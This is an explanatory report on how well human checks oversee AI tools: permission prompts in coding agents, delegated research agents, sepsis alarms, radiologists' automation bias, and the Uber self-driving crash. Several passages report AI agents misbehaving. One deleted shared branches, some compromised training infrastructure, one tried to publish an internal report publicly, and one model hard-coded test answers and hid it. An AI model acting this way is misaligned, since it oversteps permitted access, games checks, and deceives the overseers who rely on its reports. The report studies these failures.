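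The 97% approval rate is up from 93% in Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Neither number proves that people have stopped reading the commands, since a perfectly attentive reviewer would also approve 97% of them if 97% were harmless. Testing whether people are paying attention requires showing them a command they should refuse.

Anthropic tested whether people would refuse dangerous commands in permission prompts, using 1,053 paid professional testers. The testers knew they were taking part in a study, but not which behaviour the company was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it had no effect. 143 testers (13.6%) refused, while an automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in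 a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

The testers had none of their own code at stake, so an engineer working on a live system might well do better. Anthropic also had a product change to justify. But low stakes don't easily explain the decline within a session, because the stakes were just as low at the start. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, describe the same problem at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. They write that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts.

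Anthropic's data from real use provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

More encouragingly, people reject 39% of plans, so they are clearly making decisions about them. Users see a plan once, before the work starts, and it concerns what they want, whereas a permission prompt may concern the fortieth command in a row. Human approval therefore seems most useful when the system asks for it rarely and about something that matters.

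### Work handed over whole

AI companies are among the heaviest users of these agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates how often agents finish tasks from its researchers. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October, agents working without help completed 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

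These percentages cover only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate, a much smaller set than all the research at OpenAI. The mix of tasks also changed between March and October, so some of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate. Success varied widely with the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model.

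An earlier report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), shows that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output. People still set the research priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

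Close supervision is getting harder, though. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays (about 46 hours) per researcher per day. More than two thirds of researchers had daily peaks of at least four agents running at once. Nobody can read every step of that work, so the researchers have to judge most of it by its results.

### When a misreading becomes an action

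Anthropic keeps an internal log of unintended actions by its agents. In one case, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and deleted those that matched a pattern, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Anthropic attributes the mistake to an overeager model that took initiative the user had not intended.

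A chatbot that misread the same request would have displayed a command, and the user could have noticed that it applied to the shared server. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) calls this difference "action amplification": a small misinterpretation that once produced wrong text now changes data or permissions. The model can therefore do more damage even if it is as reliable as before.

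In a more serious incident in July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. On 20 July it shut down the service it used to run training, and later restored it with significant additional restrictions. Computing devoted to reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their work within the new limits.

OpenAI's report doesn't explain what the agents were trying to do. The incident may have been an accident, like the deleted branches, or something closer to loss of control, although OpenAI could still shut the service down.

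### Why the tools became agents

Gwern predicted that people would drop the human check because waiting for it costs too much. Many programmers have dropped it, but this could also have happened because training made the models more agent-like regardless of what customers wanted, or because the companies decided to sell agents.

The evidence that customers wanted agents is strong. When Claude Code still asked for permission by default, users chose to bypass the prompts from the start in a quarter of sessions. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point bypassed the prompts or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer.

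Johnston and colleagues found that the number of active Codex users increased more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth outside its original audience of software developers. The share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person an estimated eight hours or longer rose nearly tenfold. The researchers worked for OpenAI or were paid by it, but these figures describe what customers did, which is harder to distort than survey answers.

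There is also a hint that users' habits matter separately from the models' abilities. Anthropic looked at the longest turns in Claude Code, roughly the top one in a thousand. Between October 2025 and January 2026 their length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. If better models alone had caused this, the length should have jumped with each release. It rose smoothly instead, which suggests that people were also learning to trust the agent with bigger jobs. (It fell back somewhat after mid-January, when the number of users was growing fast.)

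The explanation based on training is more worrying for anyone who hopes to keep AI systems as tools. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argues that training rewards whatever succeeds. Long, hard tasks require initiative, so a system trained to succeed at them tends to become more driven and agent-like, even if its developers would prefer a docile tool.

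Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from 2025, sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected answers without solving the problem. Users reported that it sometimes hid what it had done. Neither the users nor Anthropic's engineers wanted this, but the training had rewarded undetected cheating.

This shows that training can make a model persist toward the wrong target, but not that training moves it from giving advice to taking action. A model that can only return text remains a chatbot, however hard the problems in its training, until someone connects it to files and commands. Training better explains how a model behaves once it has that access. In one incident that Anthropic describes, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site before the automated check stopped it. The agent was trying to finish the job, and no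 one had given it a goal of publishing company documents.

Developers can also train agents to defer to people. Anthropic trains Claude to ask questions when a task is ambiguous, and Claude Code stopped to ask more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. It may not stop at the right moments, but the increase suggests that effectiveness doesn't inevitably drive out deference, since harder tasks should then have brought fewer questions.

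The developers' own decisions account most directly for the step from text to action. Companies connected their models to files and commands, and announced that they were doing so. *Aren't AIs just tools?* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicting in January 2025 that agents would "join the workforce" that year. Claude Code's default mode is also a setting. A user can press two keys to change whether the same model asks before acting or goes ahead.

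Customer demand and developers' decisions are hard to separate, since companies build what they expect to sell. Developers probably let the assistants take actions because they expected customers to want it, and customers then removed checks faster than developers loosened the default settings. Training shaped what the agents did with fewer checks. If this is right, a company could still offer a capable tool, but to keep it a tool, the company would have to resist customers' demand for fewer checks.

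### Where people still decide

The prediction has not come true everywhere, even in programming. About 14% of the sessions in Anthropic's June study consisted of planning a change or working out how existing software behaves, so some people use an agent as an adviser. Johnston and colleagues found that adoption of Codex was lower and more uneven outside OpenAI than inside the company, where it had largely replaced ChatGPT for business use. Anthropic has made auto mode the default but still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves before high-stakes changes to live systems.

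Programming is also an unusually easy field in which to hand work over to an AI agent, because a programmer can run the code to see whether it works, compare it with the old version and usually undo a change. In a sample of 998,481 actions by agents that outside customers had built on Claude, Anthropic classed only 0.8% as irreversible. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent.

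Anthropic conjectures that trust may grow more slowly in law, medicine and finance, where checking an answer can take a lot of effort, but its own data are mixed. On a ten-point scale of autonomy, agents that retrieved patients' medical records scored 3.2, while agents that traded cryptocurrency scored 7.7. Claude generated these scores, and some of the trades may have been simulated, but high stakes alone don't seem to keep a person in charge.

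Liability may do more. In US federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for its contents, even if software drafted all of it. A law firm can automate the research and writing, but a person must still sign. This rule doesn't ensure that the signer reads the filing carefully. Kasneci and Kasneci warn that human review can be nominal if reviewers lack the time, evidence or authority to disagree. Signing could become as automatic at the end of a long day of drafts as approving a fiftieth command.

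## Hospital prediction tools: a sepsis alarm and a mammography experiment

A hospital alarm that only warns staff is a nearly pure case of Tool AI. It can't order a drug or move a patient, so a doctor or nurse must decide whether to act. Patients' safety therefore depends on how good the warnings are and on whether staff can recognise the bad ones. Much of the evidence on the quality of warnings comes from sepsis alarms, and much of the evidence on whether staff catch errors comes from experiments with radiologists.

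### What the Epic Sepsis Model computes

Epic Systems makes the electronic records software that many American hospitals use. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Every 15 to 20 minutes, the first version calculates a score from 0 to 100 using the age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medicines and procedures in a patient's record.

The method is logistic regression. It multiplies each item *x* from the record by a weight *w*, adds up the results, and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1:

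```
risk = 1 / (1 + e^-(w0 + w1*x1 + w2*x2 + ...))
```

Epic chose the weights by fitting this formula to past patients at three health systems. The model doesn't compare treatments or plan anything, so it is far simpler than the tool Karnofsky imagined. Each hospital sets a threshold score. Once a patient reaches it, staff see a warning when they open the patient's chart.

### How the first version performed

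Hundreds of hospitals were using the model before anyone had adequately evaluated it, according to Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They compared its scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays (7%), and the model produced alerts in 6,971 (18%). Four measures summarise the result:

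- *AUROC: 0.63.* The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Tossing a coin would give 0.5, and a perfect model would give 1.
- *Sensitivity: 33%.* This is the share of patients with sepsis for whom the alarm went off. It missed the other 1,709.
- *Specificity: 83%.* This is the share of patients without sepsis for whom the alarm stayed silent.
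- *Positive predictive value: 12%.* This is the share of alerts that were correct. Staff would have to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

Doctors had often recognised the sepsis anyway. Only 183 of the patients whom the model correctly flagged had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 patients with an alert.

Epic disputed the findings. *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Jercich) reports the company's reply that the researchers had chosen a low threshold and that a higher one would have reduced the false positives. A higher threshold would have done that, but it would also have missed more than two thirds of the cases. A committee at the hospital had chosen the threshold, a score of 6, from the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested, according to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran,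 Tjandra and colleagues, 2024). The choice of threshold doesn't affect the AUROC.

### Why most alarms are false

The alarm did not go off for 83% of patients without sepsis, but 88% of its alerts were still wrong because patients without sepsis greatly outnumber patients with it.

| Michigan, 2018–2019 | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
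| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The alarm was wrong about only 17% of the patients without sepsis, but 17% of 35,903 is 6,128 people. It was right about 843. The positive predictive value is 843 / 6,971, or 12%. In general, if *p* is the share of patients who develop the condition:

```
positive predictive value =
    sensitivity * p / (sensitivity * p + (1 - specificity) * (1 - p))
```

A much better alarm would have the same problem. Suppose its sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. In a hospital where 70 of every 1,000 patients develop sepsis, it catches 63 of them and wrongly flags 93 of the other 930, so 40% of its alerts are correct. In a hospital where only 20 of every 1,000 develop sepsis, it catches 18 and wrongly flags 98, so 16% of its alerts are correct. Staff at the second hospital would find the alarm far less believable, even though its sensitivity and specificity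 are the same.

Half of the Michigan alerts would have been correct if the model had kept the same sensitivity but wrongly flagged only 843 patients, or 2.3% of those without sepsis. Raising the alert threshold is the simple way to reduce false alarms to that level, but the model would then miss more patients with sepsis.

False alarms take up time because staff have to examine the patient, and they can also lead to unnecessary tests and antibiotics. Staff who see many false alarms may stop responding. This is a reasonable reaction to an alarm that is usually wrong, but it means doctors will sometimes ignore a correct warning.

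### Learning from the doctors' own suspicions

Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, well above Michigan's 0.63. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to what Epic trained the model to predict. Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes and dated the start of each case to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or lab work. The model therefore learned to predict only the sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it.

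The model's inputs add to the problem because they include the medicines that doctors order. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics. Past patients who received such orders often did have sepsis, so at 12:15 the model's score rises and the alarm goes off. At three o'clock the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis. The alarm counts as nearly three hours' warning, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis when it went off. Researchers call this "label leakage", because information about the answer has leaked into the data that the model uses to predict it.

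Kamran and colleagues measured the effect in 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan by excluding scores produced after doctors appeared to suspect sepsis. They treated an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign of suspicion. Lactate is a substance that builds up in the blood in severe illness.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
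| All scores until the patient left hospital | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before any sign that doctors suspected it | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUROC of 0.47 is slightly worse than chance. Some of the drop may be because the record contains fewer tests and orders early in a stay. But a warning is most useful before anyone suspects sepsis, and in 85% of the sepsis cases the doctors' orders came before the patient met the definition.

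The alarm was also late in Texas. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covered 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in Houston during 2023. Among patients who had both sepsis and an alert, half of the alerts came after the sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes. The alarm was live during the study, so some alerts may have prompted the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis, which would make the alarm look better than it was.

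### Version 2 and the differences between hospitals

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients' data. Epic trained it on a standard clinical definition of sepsis. By August 2025, 95 health organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

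Those figures come from *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), a test of version 2 on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. Each system had retrained the model on its own records. To compare them fairly, the researchers set each system's threshold so that the alarm caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Threshold needed | Correct alerts | Median warning |
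|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 7.3 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 10.3 hours |
| Emory, Georgia | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 1.9 hours |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 4.2 hours |

Version 2 was clearly better than version 1. On the same patients, version 1 had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84, and only 7% to 14% of its alerts were correct. Still, at least 74% of version 2's alerts were false at every hospital system. Its AUROC was highest at MetroHealth, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct there than at Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth.

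The thresholds also varied widely. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37 instead of its own 14, the alarm would have missed many more cases. Wong and colleagues think the model does better on patients who arrive with sepsis than on those who develop it in hospital, whose illnesses tend to be more complicated. The two systems with the lowest AUROCs were specialist centres with more of these patients.

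Version 2 is unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded from the results patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. At Michigan this removed 30% of the sepsis cases. An alarm that catches 60% of the remaining 70% catches about 42% of all cases.

Version 2 seems to depend much less on the doctors' own suspicions. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, found a larger drop in one variant of this test. Across 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in New England, the AUROC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 before the first lactate order. They ran the model without alerting staff, so it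 could not have affected treatment.

They also found that the score's accuracy depends on which definition of sepsis a hospital uses. Three official definitions gave 5,832, 3,881 and 2,366 cases among the same patients, with AUROCs of 0.89, 0.85 and 0.94 respectively. Both Epic and hospitals have to choose a definition because there is no single test for sepsis.

The usual way of scoring an alarm can also overstate how well it works. Most studies take the highest score from a patient's stay and count each patient once, but staff have to deal with every alert. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, compared this method with counting every prediction, using 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. Version 2 had an AUROC of 0.86 and gave six false alerts for each true one when counted by patient.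 The AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one, when every prediction was counted and sepsis had eight hours to appear.

Many hospitals let staff mute repeated alerts. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the AUROC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alerts muted later correct ones. The hospitals they studied used the standard model. Retraining it on local data would probably have improved all of these numbers.

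*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three studies of version 1, covering 922,754 patients. The combined AUROC was 0.65, and individual hospitals ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. Every hospital used the same formula and weights, so the differences must come from the patients, the definitions of sepsis, and how each hospital treats and records its cases. This is an ordinary form of distribution shift. Nothing changed suddenly, so a hospital was unlikely to notice the problem unless it tested the alarm on its own patients, as Michigan did.

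A doctor at the bedside is even less able to notice. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects diagnosis, points out that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and can't judge how the model performs across a whole population. When the alarm misses a patient, they also have no alert to check.

### An alert linked to fewer deaths

The studies of Epic's model measured how well it predicts sepsis, but did not establish whether it saves lives. Some evidence suggests that a different alarm, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), does. Azamfirei, Cehan and colleagues (2026), in *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, summarise a study of 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals. After adjustment for differences between patients, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. The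 95% confidence interval runs from 1.7 to 5.1 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

The study can't show that the alert caused the difference, because nobody assigned patients at random to a fast or slow response. A ward with enough nurses may both confirm alerts quickly and treat patients better in other ways. The study also compared fast responses with slow or absent ones, rather than hospitals with and without the alarm. Even if the benefit is real, it depends on a clinician looking at the alert and acting on it.

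### Radiologists who saw wrong suggestions

When a tool is usually right, the danger is that people will follow it when it is wrong. In 2023, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested this with 27 radiologists in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. Each radiologist graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image is. Beside each image, the researchers showed a grade that they had chosen themselves but presented as coming from an AI system.

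The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. They had been reading mammograms for an average of five months, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so years of practice evidently offered only partial protection.

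The radiologists' only task was to grade images, so this problem differs from the inattention of someone supervising a machine that acts, as in the crash of Uber's test car in Tempe.

The experiment has important limits. Thirty per cent of the test suggestions were wrong, far more than a hospital would accept from a real system, and no patient's health depended on the answers. It also compared right suggestions with wrong ones and had no readings without AI, so the gap combines the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones.

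Other experiments did include unaided readings. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery). On scans where the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without the AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable with or without the AI. Each group made only 30 such readings, but the result is more encouraging about experts than Dratsch's.

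An AI can also mislead people by failing to mark a problem. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British radiology readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so these numbers don't measure how often this happens in a clinic.

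### What a human check is worth

A common argument for human review is that harm occurs only if both the person and the machine fail. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, gives an example in which a person catches 80% of laboratory hazards and an AI catches 70%. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of hazards, far fewer than either would miss alone.

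The general formula is:

```
P(both wrong) = P(machine wrong) * P(person wrong, given machine wrong)
```

Independence means that the person is no more likely to be wrong when the AI is wrong than when it is right. Radpour warns that the gain shrinks if people defer to the AI, and we can estimate by how much from Dratsch's figures. The AI's suggestions were wrong 30% of the time in that experiment. The "independent" column below assumes that the radiologists would have erred at the same rate in those cases as when the suggestion was right.

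| Radiologists | Both wrong, if independent | Both wrong, as measured |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 6.1% | 24.1% |
| Moderately experienced | 5.6% | 22.6% |
| Very experienced | 5.3% | 16.4% |

If the radiologists' errors had been independent of the tool's, the inexperienced group's check should have reduced a 30% error rate to about 6%. It reduced the rate only to 24%. The figures that assume independence are somewhat optimistic, because correct suggestions probably made the radiologists more accurate than they would have been alone. But even if they had graded only 60% of cases correctly without help, independent errors would have coincided in 12% of cases, half the observed rate.

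Radpour's calculation also assumes that a hazard is dealt with if either the person or the AI notices it. But a radiologist has to give one answer, and can reject a correct suggestion as well as accept a wrong one. Counting both kinds of error, the inexperienced radiologists graded about 62% of the 40 test mammograms correctly and the very experienced ones about 71%. The suggestions alone were right 70% of the time. In this experiment, adding an inexperienced radiologist gave worse results than using the suggestions alone, and adding a very experienced one barely improved them.

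The same reasoning applies to the permission prompts in Claude Code. Even someone who would be competent working alone adds little as a second check if they approve nearly everything.

### Can people learn to resist wrong advice?

According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch suggested showing users how confident the system is in each output, teaching them how it reasons, and making sure they feel accountable for their own decisions. These remedies are sensible, but there is little evidence yet that they are enough.

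Training did not fully protect doctors from a language model's errors in one randomised trial that Sánchez reviews. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received the model's suggestions with serious errors planted in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received the unaltered suggestions. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped. A persuasive explanation of a wrong answer can also increase trust in that answer.

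Doubting the advice isn't always enough to prevent errors either. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 68 clinicians, mostly nurses, a series of fictional cases with AI recommendations. On average, the clinicians trusted the wrong recommendations less than the right ones, but they still accepted half of the wrong ones and rejected 16% of the right ones. They had good reason to be careful, because more than half of the recommendations were wrong and they learned after each case whether the recommendation had been correct.

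Another possible remedy is to have people form an opinion before they see the AI's. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) had 94 radiographers and students examine X-rays of arms and hands before seeing the AI's answer. The AI's feedback improved accuracy overall, but not when the AI was wrong or when students looked at X-rays that showed an injury or disease. The system had performed well in laboratory tests but was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations from a real hospital, another case of distribution shift.

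Automation bias may have little to do with whether advice comes from a machine. Sánchez cites an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by about the same amount in both cases. If that is typical, a second opinion has some of the same weakness when the second doctor sees the first one's answer.

### Losing the skill to check

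A person who checks a machine also needs to stay able to do the job. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), whose study Sánchez reviews, looked at this in four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The AI marks possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

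Before, the 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The doctors may have come to rely on the marks and searched less carefully without them. But the study was not randomised, so the patients examined without AI in the second period may have differed from those in the first. Three months is also too short to show whether the loss would last. If the effect is real, it weakens the human check by making the person more likely to be wrong even when working independently, which the formula above does not account for.

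### Trials in which AI support helped

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from breast screening in Sweden. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 women either to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to reading with AI support. Sánchez reports these results:

| Result | With AI support | Standard reading |
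|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers appearing between screenings, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Reading work also fell by 44%. Radiologists in the AI group found more cancers with no loss of specificity, meaning they didn't call back a larger share of women without cancer. The trial also showed that AI support did not meaningfully increase cancers appearing between screenings, which include those that radiologists missed. These cancers were less common in the AI group, but the difference could be due to chance. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary treatment of harmless cancers, and it tested one AI system in one national programme.

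AI also helped doctors with colonoscopy while they were using it. In a randomised trial of 685 patients by Repici and colleagues, it raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. Most of the extra adenomas were small, and the trial did not follow patients to see whether fewer developed cancer.

These results are consistent with Dratsch's. MASAI measured the average effect of a real system, while Dratsch measured what happens when the system is wrong. Suppose a radiologist grades 70% of mammograms correctly alone, 80% with a correct AI suggestion and 20% with a wrong one. If a fraction *e* of the suggestions are wrong, average accuracy is 80% − 60% × *e*, so the AI helps as long as *e* is below one sixth. At Dratsch's error rate of 30%, accuracy falls to 62%, but at 5% it rises to 77%.

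Even in the 5% case, the radiologist gets only one in five right when the system's suggestion is wrong, compared with seven in ten when working without it. Most patients benefit, but those whose images the system gets wrong are worse off than they would be without it. If a trial reports only averages, they could easily hide this harm.

The kind of task probably matters as well. Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult written cases and let some of the doctors use GPT-4, a 2023 language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

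Sánchez suggests a reason, though nobody has tested it directly. A radiologist can quickly check a spot that an AI marks on a mammogram by looking at it. But checking an AI's proposed diagnosis for a complicated case takes much of the same reasoning as making the diagnosis from scratch, so a doctor who could do it reliably would have less need of the tool.

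## Uber's test car in Tempe: a narrow system supervised by a person

Someone supervising a self-driving car may have nothing to do for hours and then have two seconds to act, whereas a radiologist who checks an AI's suggestion has to look at the image and give an answer. On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49 (KPBS, 2019), as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The car was driving itself, with an Uber employee in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

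The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and driving software. The software was narrow and worked only on routes that Uber had mapped in advance, but it steered, accelerated and braked without needing a person's approval.

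### The last six seconds

The road was dry and had working street lamps, but no crosswalk where Herzberg was crossing. The car was going 44 mph when its radar first detected her about 350 feet away, 5.6 seconds before the impact. From then on, the software kept reclassifying her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
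| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from the usual goal of that type of object. A vehicle in a lane, for example, would normally continue along the lane. The software assigned no goal to an unknown object, so it treated the object as stationary.

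Whenever the software changed an object's classification, it discarded the object's past positions. It couldn't calculate speed or direction from a single position, so after each change it treated Herzberg as an object that had just appeared. When a classification lasted a little longer, the software predicted that she would travel along the left lane like ordinary traffic, although she was walking across the road toward the car's path the whole time.

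The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and even if it had, it might not have predicted that she would cross the road. By default, it did not predict that pedestrians would cross outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from a person's movement, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her to the right. By 1.2 seconds, she was fully in the car's path and the plan no longer worked.

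### A deliberate delay before braking

The software then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do in an emergency. Uber counted a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. The delay gave the software time to check that the danger was real and the operator time to take over, but the operator got no alert when it began.

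After the pause, the software would brake up to those limits only if doing so would avoid the collision. If braking could only make the crash less severe, the software would sound an alarm and slow the car gently. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Uber had added the pause because it worried about false alarms, which could make the car brake violently for no reason and be hit from behind. Other vehicles had run into the back of Uber's self-driving test cars in 25 of the 37 crashes and incidents recorded in the previous 18 months. The NTSB accepted that a short pause might be reasonable in an experimental system, but it objected to combining the pause with a rule that kept the car from braking hard to soften a crash.

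Removing the pause alone would not have helped much. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the pause began. By a rough calculation, even if it had braked immediately within Uber's limits, it would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph, because the software limited how quickly braking could increase. Uber later raised that limit from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed, which would have reduced the impact speed to a little over 20 mph.

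The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize commands if both systems sent them. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Volvo's system avoided hitting her in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but a British research centre tested the standard car with a crash dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it.

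### The person in the driver's seat

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down toward the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

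An attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The NTSB estimated that such a driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start braking.

The NTSB calls the operator's distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", in which people stop properly monitoring a machine that rarely fails. Unlike automation bias, complacency doesn't involve a wrong suggestion from the machine. It tends to get worse as the machine improves. The operator had completed this route in self-driving mode 73 times. On the first loop that night, she looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road without incident.

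Until the autumn of 2017, each Uber test car carried a second employee, who recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, who recorded events on a tablet, so that it could run more cars. This made supervising the car harder, because the operator sometimes had to look away from the road as part of the job. Fortune (2019) reported that Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, still used two people.

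### What the NTSB blamed

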